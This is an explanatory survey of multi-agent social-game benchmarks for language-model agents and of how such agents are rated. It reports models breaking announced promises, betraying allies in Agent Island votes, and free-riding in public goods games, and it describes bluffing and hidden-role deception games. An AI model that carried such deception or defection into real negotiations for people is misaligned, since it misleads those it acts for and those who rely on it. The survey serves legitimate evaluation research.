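# Social-game benchmarks for language-model agents: coalition, elimination and scheduling games as tests of cooperation

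## What is a social-game benchmark?

A social-game benchmark is a test in which several AI agents play a game against one another, usually talking as they play, and the rules determine each agent's score, called its payoff. An agent is a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, together with its prompt and any code around it. A suite is a set of games that the same agents play under one protocol. Researchers build these tests because companies have begun to let agents buy, negotiate and settle disputes for people, and an agent's results in such work depend partly on what other agents do.

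*Agent Island* (Murphy, 2026) includes excerpts from one match of a game modelled on the television show *Survivor*. Seven models play under code names. In each of five rounds, the players talk privately in pairs, give short speeches to the whole group, and then vote in secret to remove one player. The five eliminated players then choose the winner from the remaining two, and the winner takes everything.

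In round one, a player called ZJLW proposed an alliance to another called XTFR. They agreed not to vote for each other and to vote together against whoever gave the weakest speech. In round three they renewed the pact, with an exception for evasive or contradictory play, and then both voted out QSZX, who had just warned the other players that two of the speeches sounded coordinated. By round five only ZJLW, XTFR and PXBB remained, and XTFR voted ZJLW out. In its closing speech, XTFR cited that vote as proof that it had put a rule above a friendship, but PXBB won the game.

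It is hard to say whether XTFR betrayed ZJLW, because the excerpts show no pact in force for round five, and even if there was one, the exception might have covered the vote. But the offer, the vote and the excuse are all on record, and no outside grader was needed to determine who won.

### Fixed question sets

Most tests of language models are fixed lists of questions with an answer key. Some test social reasoning, typically by describing a conversation and asking what one of the characters knows or believes. He, Zhou and Sap (2026), in *SOCIALGYM*, grant that these lists give reproducible scores, but object that they cannot test behaviour over many turns. The characters exist only in the text of the question and never react to the model. An agent that makes a promise keeps or breaks it later, when keeping it may put the agent at a disadvantage. Persuasion requires a listener who could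 have acted otherwise, and an agent can betray a partner only after the partner has relied on it.

An agent's behaviour can change within a few rounds, which a one-round test would miss. In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), five copies of a model played ten rounds of the Diner's Dilemma, in which everyone orders a cheap or an expensive meal and the table splits the bill equally. Each player announced its order before placing it. Copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 departed from their announcements 100 per cent of the time in the first round, 6 per cent in the second, and between 12 and 28 per cent after that.

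A fixed set of questions can still test part of what a live game tests. In a companion experiment in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed nine models a game and a list of what each player had publicly promised to do, including a promise assigned to the model itself, and asked for its final move. The models broke the promise in 56.6 per cent of scenarios. The researchers wrote the promises so that every model faced the same temptations. This meant that the models had not chosen their promises, and because there were no live opponents, no other player had come to trust them.

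Murphy's more practical complaint is that fixed questions leak into the text companies use to train new models, and that they can't be used to distinguish models once every model can answer them. In a game, the opponents can improve along with the agent being tested.

### Payoffs, equilibria and talk

Game theory describes a situation by listing the players, the actions each can take, and each player's payoff for every combination of actions. In the simplest case, two players choose at the same time and both know all the payoffs. In the tables below, the first number in each cell is the payoff to the player who picks the row, and the second is the payoff to the player who picks the column.

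In a **zero-sum game**, one player's gain is the other's loss. The usual example is matching pennies, in which one player wins if the two coins match and the other wins if they differ.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

In a **common-interest game**, the players want the same outcome and only have to find it. For example, two friends who are separated in a strange town and cannot contact each other want to end up in the same place, and do not care which.

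| | Station | Café |
|---|---|---|
| **Station** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Café** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a **mixed-motive game**, which lies between these, the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs here are the ones Affonso (2026) used to test 25 models in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*.

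| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions from which no player can gain by changing only their own action. The meeting game has two obvious equilibria, one where both players go to the station and one where both go to the café. In matching pennies, the loser under any fixed pair of choices would gain by switching, so the only equilibrium has both players choosing at random with equal probability. In the prisoner's dilemma, defection pays more whatever the other player does (5 against 3 if the other cooperates, 1 against 0 if the other defects), so mutual defection is the only equilibrium. But both players would get 3 instead of 1 if they both cooperated. This improvement over what players get without cooperating is called a joint gain, and much of this literature is about whether agents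 can achieve it.

Repeating the game lets players reward or punish each other for earlier moves, which can make cooperation the better choice. Suppose that another round follows each round with probability *p*, and that the other player cooperates until the first defection and then defects for good. Cooperating throughout earns 3/(1 − *p*) on average. Defecting straight away earns 5 now and 1 in every round after that, or 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*) on average. Cooperation does at least as well whenever *p* is one half or more. This no longer holds if both players know that, say, round ten is the last. Nobody can punish a defection in round ten, so both defect there. Cooperating in round nine therefore cannot improve what happens in round ten, so both defect in round nine too, and so on back to the start. Game theorists call this reasoning backward induction. People do not always follow it fully, and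 Affonso cites experiments in which 10 to 20 per cent of them still cooperate in the final round.

Most messages in these games are **cheap talk**, meaning that sending them doesn't itself change anyone's payoff or commit the sender to anything. How useful they are depends on the game's payoffs. The lost friends need only one message, "I'm going to the station", because the speaker has no reason to lie. In matching pennies, a player's announcement of their move is worthless. In a mixed-motive game, an announcement may be honest or deceptive, and the listener has to work out which.

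The behaviour of current models varies widely between games. In *When Agents Lie*, Claude Opus 4.6 kept all its announcements in Weakest Link, a game that pays everyone according to the smallest effort anyone makes, but broke 61.9 per cent of them in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where one player must bear a cost or all of them lose. The number of broken promises is also a poor guide to harm. In the Diner's Dilemma, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Meta's Llama-4-Maverick both broke their announcements more than 96 per cent of the time. The GPT players repeatedly ordered the expensive meal and earned the equilibrium payoff of 2.00 each. The Llama players announced the expensive meal but ordered the cheap one, and earned 2.99 each, just below the 3.00 that players earn when everyone orders the cheap meal.

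The last term is **private information**, which is anything that one player knows and another does not. The Agent Island match has many examples. PXBB voted against QSZX in round two, but QSZX learned this only in round three, when PXBB admitted it. Until then, QSZX had been honouring an understanding with PXBB.

### Willingness, skill and capability

A score from such a game may reflect different things. One is *willingness to cooperate*, or how often an agent takes the cooperative option when the alternative would benefit it more. Another is *skill at reaching one's own goals among others*, which sometimes calls for cooperation and sometimes for a refusal or a bluff. A third is *general capability*, which also helps the model do well on tests of knowledge and reasoning that it takes alone.

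The phrase "social intelligence" does not make clear which of these an author means. Shoresh, Kraus and Loewenstein (2026), in *Communicate-Predict-Act*, the paper behind the COMPACT arena, define it as the ability to achieve objectives in settings that mix cooperation and competition, and they measure it by the rewards an agent collects, which makes it a measure of skill. The 2024 Concordia Contest was about cooperative ability instead. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, also describe decisions that optimise outcomes through social exchange, but in most of their experiments they count how often a model cooperates or pays to punish someone who did not.

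In one experiment with a public goods game, the model that was better at reasoning cooperated far less often. Each of four players decides whether to put an endowment into a common pot, which the experimenters double and share out equally. If the endowment is 100 points and everyone contributes, everyone ends with 200. A lone free-rider ends with 250 and leaves the three contributors with 150 each. If nobody contributes, all four stay at 100. OpenAI's GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 single-round trials, while OpenAI's o1, the stronger reasoner, which works through a problem at length before it answers, contributed in 20.

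Li and Shirado then ran ten-round games with different mixtures of the two models. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on its contributions. But all-o1 groups averaged only 740 points, against 3,932 for all-GPT-4o groups. o1 was the more capable reasoner but cooperated much less, so how skilled it appears depends on which models it plays with.

Those models are old by now, and the result does not establish a general rule about reasoning. The pattern was uneven even within the same experiment. Claude 3.7 Sonnet contributed in 99 trials without extended reasoning and 93 with it, while DeepSeek-V3, which has no explicit reasoning stage, cooperated in only 3 of 100 prisoner's dilemmas. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) also describes reasoning models that become free-riders in public goods games. *Same Method, Different Task* (2026) calls the wider evidence mixed and proposes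 that better reasoning moves a model towards whatever the stated incentives reward. If that is right, reasoning models should cooperate more than other models in games whose rules reward cooperation.

Affonso gives newer and broader evidence for the same separation, from 25 models and 38 games. The models scored fairly alike in coordination (0.62 to 0.85) and in a measure of strategic depth (0.54 to 0.90), but their cooperation rates in the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37 per cent of the time when they play once. A model's skill at coordination is therefore a very poor guide to whether it will cooperate when it could gain more by defecting.

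A cooperation rate is ambiguous evidence of a model's disposition, though. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 56.9 per cent of the time in the tenth and last round, where nobody could retaliate. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and then never in round ten. Affonso is inclined to think that the Claude models treat cooperation as valuable in itself, but concedes that they may not be applying backward induction. An agent that has not noticed the gain from defecting gets the same rate as one that noticed and declined. Distinguishing the two requires more evidence than the payoffs, and probably more than the model's own written reasoning.

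### History

The oldest work in this area uses *Diplomacy*, a board game in which players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves all at once. Sarit Kraus and Daniel Lehmann described an automated negotiator for it in 1995. In 2022 a team at Meta reported human-level play by Cicero, an agent that combined a language model with strategic reasoning. This work directly influenced today's suites. Kraus co-authored the COMPACT arena, and Shoresh and colleagues describe COMPACT's elimination game as a simplified *Diplomacy* without the board. Melting Pot (2021) is a suite for evaluating groups of agents trained by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error for a reward.

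*SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), first circulated in 2023, brought conversation among language models to the fore. Two agents play characters in an everyday scene, each with a goal that the other cannot see. For example, two friends are camping on a cold night; one wants to keep the only blanket and the other wants to share it. They have up to 20 turns to speak, gesture, act or walk away. The suite has 90 such scenes and 40 characters. The scenes have no payoffs; GPT-4 read each transcript and graded the players on seven scales, including goal completion (0 to 10), the effect on the relationship (−5 to 5) and the keeping of secrets (−10 to 0). Its grades tracked human ones best on goals, money and relationships. Language models have known biases as judges, such as favouring long answers. He and colleagues, two of whom had worked on SOTOPIA, later extended its conversation loop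 to larger groups and used game rules to decide the result. They also ran a SOTOPIA-style judge over their own matches. It favoured the higher-scoring player in 92.5 per cent of comparisons, though the transcripts it read included the outcomes. Without the goal scale, agreement fell to 81 per cent.

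## Which suites exist, and how is a match played?

Most suites built after SOTOPIA score each player by the rules of the game or the votes of the other players, instead of using a grader as SOTOPIA does. But the suites differ in who can talk to whom, what each player knows and which models take part, so two suites described as tests of social intelligence may have little in common.

### The COMPACT arena

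COMPACT stands for communicate, predict, act, which are the three stages of every round in every game. First, the players exchange a limited number of messages in pairs, in ordinary language. Then each player reviews its conversations and the game so far, and privately predicts what each of the others will do. Finally, each player reasons about its own move, and all the players move at the same time.

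Because players talk only in pairs, three who want to act together need up to three separate conversations to agree on a plan, and any of them can tell each of the other two something different. In Agent Island, players also have to make speeches to everyone, which should make it easier to catch someone contradicting themselves.

Payoffs depend only on the moves, so a correct prediction earns nothing in itself. Shoresh and colleagues compare each prediction with what the other player then did, and use the accuracy as their measure of theory of mind. But making predictions may also change how the models play, since a model that has just written down what it expects from each rival might choose better than one that wasn't asked to. Shoresh and colleagues reran the games without messages to see what talking contributed. A similar rerun without predictions would be needed to see what predicting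 contributed.

The arena has five games. In Coalition, players negotiate over who joins a group and how the group divides its winnings. In Survivor, players have lives and ammunition, and the last one standing wins. In Scheduler, players have different preferences among a set of options, and all do worst if they cannot agree on one. The other two games are Tragedy of the Commons and HUPI.

Every game comes in versions for two, three, four and five players, which makes 20 game types. The positions are symmetric, meaning all players start with equivalent information and chances of reward, and the rules involve no luck. An agent therefore cannot do well just because of its starting position. Shoresh and colleagues also wrote two background stories for each game, to check whether the models were reacting to the story or to the incentives. Survivor, for example, is a fight between cowboys in one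 story and between pirates in the other.

Eight models took part: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-OSS 120B and GPT-OSS 20B; Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and Qwen3-30B; Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2; Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite; and Mistral Small 3. They range from about 20 billion to about a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model whose count is a rough measure of its size. All eight came out in 2025, and none is from Anthropic. If every seat goes to a different model, eight models can form 210 groups of two to five players. With five games and two stories, that makes 2,100 possible matches. Shoresh and colleagues ran 928 of them, an average of about 46 for each game type. The models remember nothing from one match to the next, so breaking a promise can hurt a player only within the same match.

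### Tragedy of the Commons

In this game, the players share a resource that lasts only if they limit how much they take. In the fishing version, each player decides how many tonnes of fish to catch from the same fishery.

Suppose, with invented figures, that five players share 100 tonnes of fish, and that whatever they leave doubles by the next season, up to a limit of 100 tonnes. If each player takes 10 tonnes, the remaining 50 grow back to 100, and the players can repeat this every season. If one player takes 30 while the others still take 10, only 30 tonnes remain, and they grow to 60. To get back to 100, the players must leave 50 of those 60, so each can take only 2. Over the two seasons, the greedy player catches 32 tonnes and each of the others catches 12, whereas all five could have caught 20.

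Unlike in the public goods game, the stock carries over, so overfishing in one season leaves less to share in the next. This gives the players more to discuss, since they can agree on a quota before anyone fishes and must decide how to respond if someone breaks it. Taking more fish themselves would punish the offender, but it would also shrink the stock they all depend on.

### HUPI

HUPI is short for "highest unique positive integer". Each player secretly picks a whole number up to some maximum, and the player with the highest number that nobody else picked wins. The game reverses a Swedish lottery game in which the lowest unique number won.

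Take a round with five players and a maximum of 10:

| Player | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Number picked** | 10 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 8 |

The two 10s cancel, as do the two 8s, so C wins with 9. If D had picked 9 instead of 8, the 9s would also have cancelled, and E would have won without changing its pick of 8.

Shoresh and colleagues included HUPI as a test of level-*k* reasoning, which means thinking some number of steps ahead about what others are thinking. A player who doesn't think about the others might pick 10 because it is the highest number. A player who expects several others to do that should pick 9. But a player who expects everyone else to pick 9 should pick 10, and this reasoning can continue with no obvious place to stop.

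Players can escape this circle by choosing at random, and a small case shows the right odds. Suppose three players each choose 1, 2 or 3, winning is worth the same whatever the number, and nobody can talk. Let each player choose 3 with probability *h*, 2 with probability *m* and 1 with probability *l*.

- Choosing 3 wins if neither rival chooses 3, which has probability (1 − *h*)².
- Choosing 2 wins if both rivals choose 3 or both choose 1, which has probability *h*² + *l*².
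- Choosing 1 wins if both rivals choose 3 or both choose 2, which has probability *h*² + *m*².

In an equilibrium where all three players use the same odds, each number must give the same chance of winning when chosen, since otherwise a player would gain by choosing the best one more often. So *m* and *l* are equal, and solving the remaining equation gives *h* ≈ 0.46 and *m* = *l* ≈ 0.27. Each player wins about 29 per cent of rounds, and nobody wins the remaining 14 per cent because all three choose the same number.

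If the three players can talk, they could take turns winning, which would give each of them a third of the rounds instead of 29 per cent. But two of them can do better by allying against the third. If one ally picks 3 and the other picks 2, as agreed, the third player can't win. If it picks 3, the two 3s cancel and the ally with 2 wins. If it picks anything else, the ally with 3 wins. This works with any maximum, as long as the allies take the two highest numbers. A three-player HUPI match with private conversations therefore rewards forming an alliance and sticking to it, as well as guessing well.

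In the two-player version, picking the maximum is never worse than picking anything else, because a lower number wins only if the other player picks an even lower one. But if both players always pick the maximum, nobody wins. They would each win half the rounds if they took turns, which requires one player to give up a round and trust the other to give up the next.

The equilibrium is only a benchmark for an agent in the arena, because its opponents may not be fully rational. Shoresh and colleagues expect a socially intelligent player to notice when opponents are not rational and exploit it.

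### SocialGym

COMPACT puts a few games through one protocol. He and colleagues instead built SocialGym to cover as many kinds of social situation as they could, with 22 games in five families:

- *Normal-form games* are the repeated matrix games of textbooks, such as the prisoner's dilemma and rock-paper-scissors. There are six.
- *Economic games* include a public goods game, a bargaining game over ten tokens and the card-trading game Bohnanza. There are four.
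- *Bluffing games*, such as Liar's Dice and Coup, give each player hidden dice or cards to lie about. There are four.
- *Hidden-role games*, such as Werewolves and Spyfall, secretly divide the players into two teams, one of which has to find the other. There are six.
- *Social strategy games* have no hidden information at the start and turn on alliances and votes. There are two: Dead Last, and a game called Survivor that follows the television show and has little in common with COMPACT's Survivor.

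For SocialGym, He and colleagues required every game to have a result that a program can compute from the rules, whether a win, a score or survival. Several of the games are commercial, and the team simplified some of these to reduce the bookkeeping. For example, merchants in the published version of Sheriff of Nottingham handle several kinds of goods, but in SocialGym they choose only between honest goods and contraband, so the game is mainly about bribing and bluffing.

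One program runs all 22 games. It moves each game through its phases, controls who may act in each phase, and delivers each message to all players, one team or a single player. The game Werewolves uses all three kinds of delivery. Two of the six players are Werewolves, and the other four are villagers. At night, the Werewolves choose a victim in messages that only they can read. One villager, the Seer, inspects a player and privately learns the result. Another, the Witch, may use a potion. By day, the survivors talk in public and then vote to remove someone. The village wins when both Werewolves have been eliminated, and the Werewolves win once they equal or outnumber the remaining villagers.

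The Seer in such a game has information that would help its side but must persuade the others to believe it, and speaking up also shows the Werewolves whom to kill next. COMPACT cannot test this problem because none of its games has secret teams. In SocialGym, players talk freely in only eleven of the 22 games. They exchange no messages in nine, and in the other two they can make only certain fixed claims, such as a bid in Liar's Dice.

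The ten models played a tournament of 4,588 matches. He and colleagues rotated the models through every role and balanced their opponents, since a score depends on whom an agent plays. In free-for-all games, each seat went to a different model. In hidden-role games, one model filled every seat on a team. A team's win can therefore be credited to a single model, but teammates are always copies of each other. A Werewolf played by GPT-4o never has to coordinate with a partner that thinks differently, as human players nearly always do.

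SocialGym's biggest limitation is its choice of players. Three of the ten models were OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The other seven were open models from Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen families, with between 1.7 and 32 billion parameters. GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and GPT-5-mini in August 2025, so neither was new when the paper appeared in 2026. He and colleagues also ran the Qwen3 models without extended reasoning. They had access to newer models, since they used Qwen3.8-27B and Claude Haiku 5.5 to label the players' speeches. The range of sizes helps show how play changes as models grow, which was one of their aims. But the tournament cannot show what the strongest models of 2026 can do, and the weaknesses it finds may be limited to small models.

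### MindGames and SPIN-Bench

In COMPACT and SocialGym, the researchers chose the models and wrote the prompts, but anybody could enter an agent in MindGames, an open contest at the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference. *MINDGAMES* (2026), written by the organisers and participating teams, describes the contest. The 76 teams submitted 944 agents, some of which had their own memory, structured prompts or code, so a good result reflects the engineering around a model as well as the model. The organisers ran a separate division for agents built on open models with fewer than nine billion parameters, to include teams with little computing power.

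The contest had four games:

- Colonel Blotto is for two players, who secretly divide their troops among several battlefields. Whoever sends more troops to a battlefield wins it, and whoever wins more battlefields wins the round. The players cannot talk, and the game is zero-sum.
- The prisoner's dilemma has three players here instead of two. They exchange messages before each round and then privately cooperate or defect.
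- In Codenames, two teams of two compete. One partner gives a one-word clue and a number, and the other has to work out which words on the board it refers to. Each partner must guess how the other will interpret a word, but between partners there is no conflict of interest at all.
- Secret Mafia, for six players, is close to Werewolves.

Teams first improved their agents on an open ladder, where they played 25,307 games. They then froze their entries, and the organisers reset the ratings and ran 4,264 more games for the final ranking. The organisers released the records of all 29,571 games, including what each player saw and did on every turn, and a fixed set of strong entries that researchers can test new agents against after the contest. Ratings from a live contest soon go out of date because the opponents change from month to month, and the fixed set avoids this problem.

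*SPIN-Bench* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of tasks, including some with no other players. It starts with 1,280 planning problems, in which a model has to find a sequence of actions that leads from a starting position to a goal. It also includes noughts and crosses, Connect Four and chess, where the researchers compare the model's moves with those of a strong program. The two social games are Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which two to five players see everyone's cards except their own and depend on each other's hints, and *Diplomacy*, played with messages.

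This design can separate planning from dealing with other people. If a model fails at both *Diplomacy* and planning problems it faces alone, negotiation may not be why it fails at *Diplomacy*. The comparison is imperfect, though, because *Diplomacy* is also far more complicated than the planning problems. Yao and colleagues score the games by their rules. They also had Claude 3.7 Sonnet label six features of the negotiations, such as whether a proposal benefited both sides and whether the other player accepted it, and checked these labels against human ones. The models tested came out between 2023 and early 2025 and include OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1.

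Each suite also needs a rule for illegal moves and unreadable answers. In SPIN-Bench, a model gets up to ten more tries and then loses the game. In SocialGym, an unreadable answer counts as doing nothing. These choices can matter as much as the rules of the game. In MindGames, a few agents made so many errors in Secret Mafia that others could climb the rankings by outlasting them. The organisers warn that those rankings may reflect such errors as much as strategy, and consider the results from Colonel Blotto and the prisoner's dilemma much easier to interpret.

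### The suites compared

The table also includes Agent Island and the Concordia Contest, which both come up again later. Murphy ran 999 games of Agent Island. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) describes the Concordia Contest, which placed agents in mixed-motive scenarios that were new to them. The table leaves out *CoopEval* because it mainly uses its four social dilemmas to compare mechanisms that could make cooperation worthwhile, which tests the rules at least as much as the players.

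| Suite | Players | Communication | Private information | Models tested | Source of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPACT arena | 2–5 | Messages between pairs | Players' preferences; in Survivor, also their lives and ammunition | 8 models from 2025 | Payoffs under the rules |
| SocialGym | 2–6 | None in 9 games, fixed claims in 2, free conversation in 11 | Hidden cards, dice or other private state in 6 games, secret roles in 6 | 10 models, mostly small | Results under the rules |
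| Agent Island | 7 | Private talks in pairs, speeches to everyone | Private talks and secret votes | 49 models | Votes of the eliminated players |
| Concordia Contest | Varies by scenario | Ordinary language in simulated scenes | Varies by scenario | Agents that contestants submitted | Payoffs in each scenario |
| MindGames | 2–6 | None in Colonel Blotto, one-word clues in Codenames, discussion in the other two | Troop placements, the Codenames key, secret roles | 944 agents from 76 teams | Results under the rules |
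| SPIN-Bench | 1 in planning tasks, up to 7 in *Diplomacy* | Hints in Hanabi, messages in *Diplomacy*, none elsewhere | A player's own cards in Hanabi; private messages in *Diplomacy* | 17 models, not all on every task | Rules and comparison with strong programs; an LLM judge for negotiation |

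## How can agents be rated when each score depends on the other players?

An agent's payoff in a social game depends on the other players as well as its own play. In the public goods game, a player always earns more by free-riding than by contributing, yet a player in a group where everyone contributes finishes with twice as much as one in a group where everyone free-rides. Ranking agents by average payoff would therefore reward some of them for being lucky in who they played with.

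An agent's score can depend heavily on the other players. In SocialGym, He and colleagues report that GPT-5-mini's Werewolves won 89 per cent of their matches against other models but only 37 per cent when GPT-5-mini also played the villagers.

The usual solution is a rating system from chess. It considers only which of two agents scored more, not the size of their payoffs, and gives more credit for outscoring a strong opponent than a weak one.

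### The Bradley–Terry model and the Elo scale

Suppose agent A's odds of outscoring agent B are 2 to 1, and B's odds of outscoring agent C are 3 to 1. The Bradley–Terry model (1952) assumes that odds multiply along such a chain, so A's odds of outscoring C are 6 to 1.

That assumption is enough to give each agent a single number. Pick any agent as a reference, and let an agent's strength be its odds against the reference. Write *a* for A's strength and *b* for B's. A's odds against B are then A's odds against the reference, *a*, times the reference's odds against B, which are 1/*b*. Odds of *a*/*b* correspond to this probability:

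P(A outscores B) = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

The Elo scale, named after the chess statistician Arpad Elo, expresses the same model in logarithms. An agent's rating is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of its strength, plus any constant. If A's rating is *x* and B's is *y*, the formula becomes:

P(A outscores B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*y* − *x*)/400))

Equal ratings give a probability of one half. A lead of 120 points means odds of about 2 to 1, and a lead of 400 means 10 to 1. Only the difference matters, so researchers can choose any reference point for the scale. Shoresh and colleagues centre theirs on 1500, He and colleagues use 1000, and *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives the weakest model a rating of 0. A rating of 1300 in one suite therefore can't be compared with a rating of 1300 in another.

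To estimate the ratings, researchers look for the values that make the observed results most probable. If agent A outscored agent B in 8 of 12 matches, the best estimate of the odds is 2 to 1, a gap of 120 points. With more agents, a computer adjusts all the ratings together until each agent's expected number of wins, given whom it played, equals its actual number. An agent that never lost would get an infinite rating, so He and colleagues add a penalty that pulls every rating towards the average. The penalty has the most effect when there are few matches, so ratings for a single game lie closer together than overall ratings. This closeness is partly due to scarce data rather than equal skill.

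In chess, Elo is a running score. After each game, a player's rating changes by *K*(*S* − *E*), where *S* is 1 for a win, one half for a draw and 0 for a loss, *E* is the probability from the formula, and *K* is a constant. *Self-evolving expertise in complex non-verifiable subject domains* (2025) uses this method with *K* = 32 and a starting rating of 1200. If two new players meet twice and each wins once, the winner of the first game ends at about 1198.5 and the winner of the second at about 1201.5. The later game counts for slightly more, which makes sense for people, whose skill changes. But Plomecka, Yan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Schedule, Rank, Profile* that a fixed version of a model doesn't change between matches. They fit all the results at once, so the order makes no difference. They add that six matches per pair in each game would be too few for a running score to settle.

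In the COMPACT arena, GPT-5 has the highest overall rating, 1603, and Mistral Small 3 the lowest, 1420. The difference is 183 points, so the formula gives GPT-5 a probability of 1/(1 + 10^(−183/400)), or about 0.74, of outscoring Mistral. Shoresh and colleagues report that the lowest-rated agent outscored the highest about a quarter of the time, which agrees. This is a weak test, because those same matches helped to set the ratings. It does make the size of the gap clear, though: the best of the eight models is a favourite over the worst by a little under 3 to 1. (One equation in the paper relates the difference in skill to the logarithm of the probability, not of the odds. That would give the stronger agent a probability above one, and the ratings themselves come from the standard formula.)

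### Turning one match into many comparisons

The Bradley–Terry model compares two players at a time, so researchers split larger matches into pairs. A five-player match gives ten comparisons. One successful lie early in the match may affect all ten, so they are not independent evidence.

The problem is worst in team games. A Werewolves match in SocialGym sets two Werewolves against four villagers, which adds eight comparisons, all with the same result because each team shares one score. Across SocialGym's competitive games, hidden-role games make up about a third of a model's 1,012 matches but nearly half of its roughly 3,700 comparisons. He and colleagues estimate uncertainty by resampling individual comparisons. This treats one Werewolves match as eight independent results, so their confidence intervals are probably too narrow. Shoresh and colleagues avoid this error by resampling whole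 games. SocialGym's ranking itself seems little affected, because an average that weights the five game families equally produces nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.96, where 1 is identical).

Plomecka and colleagues faced the same difficulty in a ten-game suite run by Google DeepMind and Kaggle. Their leaderboard takes one result from each match and gives every game the same total weight, so quick games cannot dominate. But in two team games, the separate program that chooses which matches to run counted each match as four results. Its uncertainty estimates therefore shrank too quickly, and the researchers acknowledge that this overstated the savings in those games.

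### Parallel games

A more serious flaw in comparing players within a match is that it can rank an agent lower for cooperating, even when cooperating raises its score. Suppose three players must agree on a day. Each day is worth 3 points to one player, 2 to another and 1 to the third, and if they don't agree, they all score zero. A stubborn agent rejects every day except its favourite, its partners won't give in, and all three tie on zero. In a second match with the same partners, a flexible agent accepts its third choice. It scores 1 and its partners score 3 and 2, so it ranks last in its match despite scoring more than the stubborn agent did.

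The stubborn agent ties with both partners in its match, while the flexible agent loses to both partners in its own. A rating based on these comparisons would rank the stubborn agent first, even though the flexible agent earned more for itself and its partners.

Shoresh and colleagues use the term "spoiler" for an agent that lowers everyone's score. To treat such agents fairly, they add comparisons between *parallel games*, separate matches of the same game with the same number of players and the same opponents. In the example, the flexible agent's 1 point beats the stubborn agent's 0. Parallel games also help compare agents that seldom or never met, through the opponents they share.

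COMPACT's ratings combine both kinds of comparison: whether an agent outscores the others at its table, and whether it scores higher than another agent would have in its place. In the scheduling example, the two comparisons give opposite results, so the rating depends partly on how many of each kind the data contain.

Poker has a similar technique called duplicate deals, which Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues used for the poker part of Game Arena, a platform for matches between language models. Two models play a sequence of 100 hands, then swap seats and play the same cards again. This removes much of the luck of the cards, just as parallel games remove much of the luck in which other players a model faces.

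Neither technique removes all the luck, because models choose their words and moves partly at random, and a small early difference can change the rest of the game. When He and colleagues repeated SocialGym's Survivor with the same models in the same seats, the winner changed in 73 per cent of cases. One pair of parallel games is therefore very weak evidence for comparing two agents, and a rating needs many pairs.

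### Balanced schedules and separate ratings for each role

SocialGym instead controls for the other players by scheduling a round robin, in which every model plays every other model. Ten models form 45 pairs, and each pair meets six times in each two-player game, for 270 matches per game. In a team game, every pair also meets six times, and each model plays each side equally often. In free-for-all games, all pairs play together about equally often. A four-player game has 135 matches, and each pair plays together in about 18 of them.

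A balanced schedule is useful even though the Bradley–Terry fit already adjusts for the strength of opponents, because that adjustment depends on how accurate the model is. If an agent does unusually well against one particular rival, a schedule that pairs them too often will inflate the agent's rating. A balanced schedule prevents this by giving that rival no more influence than any other.

Ratings also need to account for roles, because one side may have an easier task. He and colleagues rate each model twice in every hidden-role game, once for the majority side (the villagers, for example) and once for the minority (the Werewolves). In Resistance, players choose teams for missions that hidden Spies try to sabotage. As Spies, GPT-5-mini and the small model Qwen2.5-3B have similar ratings, at 1076 and 1050. On the Resistance side, GPT-5-mini is rated 1296 and Qwen2.5-3B only 603. A single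 rating would hide that nearly all the difference between them is in spotting Spies and keeping them off the teams.

A model's two ratings differ by more than 100 points in 37 of the 60 combinations of model and game. Some of the difference comes from the rules, so He and colleagues also measured the gap when every player moves at random. In Chameleon, where one player has to hide that it doesn't know a secret word, random play gives the Chameleon's side an advantage of 200 points. In Resistance it gives neither side an advantage, so any gap there comes from the models. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues used about 31,000 games of Werewolf to estimate a separate skill for each of its four roles.

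The drawback of a round robin is that the number of matches grows with the square of the number of models. Plomecka and colleagues reduce it by giving every pair in a game the same target number of matches, and lowering the target once the results show with more than 95 per cent confidence which model is stronger. They report that this saved 61.7 per cent of matches. Without the two miscounted team games, the figure is 61.9 per cent. A full round robin soon becomes impossible as more models play at each table. The 49 models in Agent Island could form nearly 86 million tables of seven, so Murphy drew the players at random and relied on the rating model to adjust for the draw.

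### The Plackett–Luce model

Agent Island also has only one winner in each game. Murphy therefore uses the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to many players. It assumes that the odds between any two players stay the same whoever else is at the table. If A's skill is twice B's, A is twice as likely as B to win, whether they play with one other agent or five. Since somebody has to win, the probabilities must add up to one, and only one formula satisfies both conditions:

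P(A wins) = A's skill / total skill of everyone at the table

With two players, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. The full model can also rank the losers by removing the winner and applying the same formula to the remaining players, but Murphy uses only the winner. A single winner among seven players gives little information, and Murphy notes that the winner-takes-all rule slows the estimation of skill.

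GPT-5.5 has the highest estimated skill, 5.64, followed by GPT-5.2 at 3.10. Between these two, the formula gives GPT-5.5 a probability of 5.64/(5.64 + 3.10), or about 0.645. (Murphy reports 0.644, which averages over the uncertainty in both skills.) GPT-5.5's lead is about 104 points on the Elo scale.

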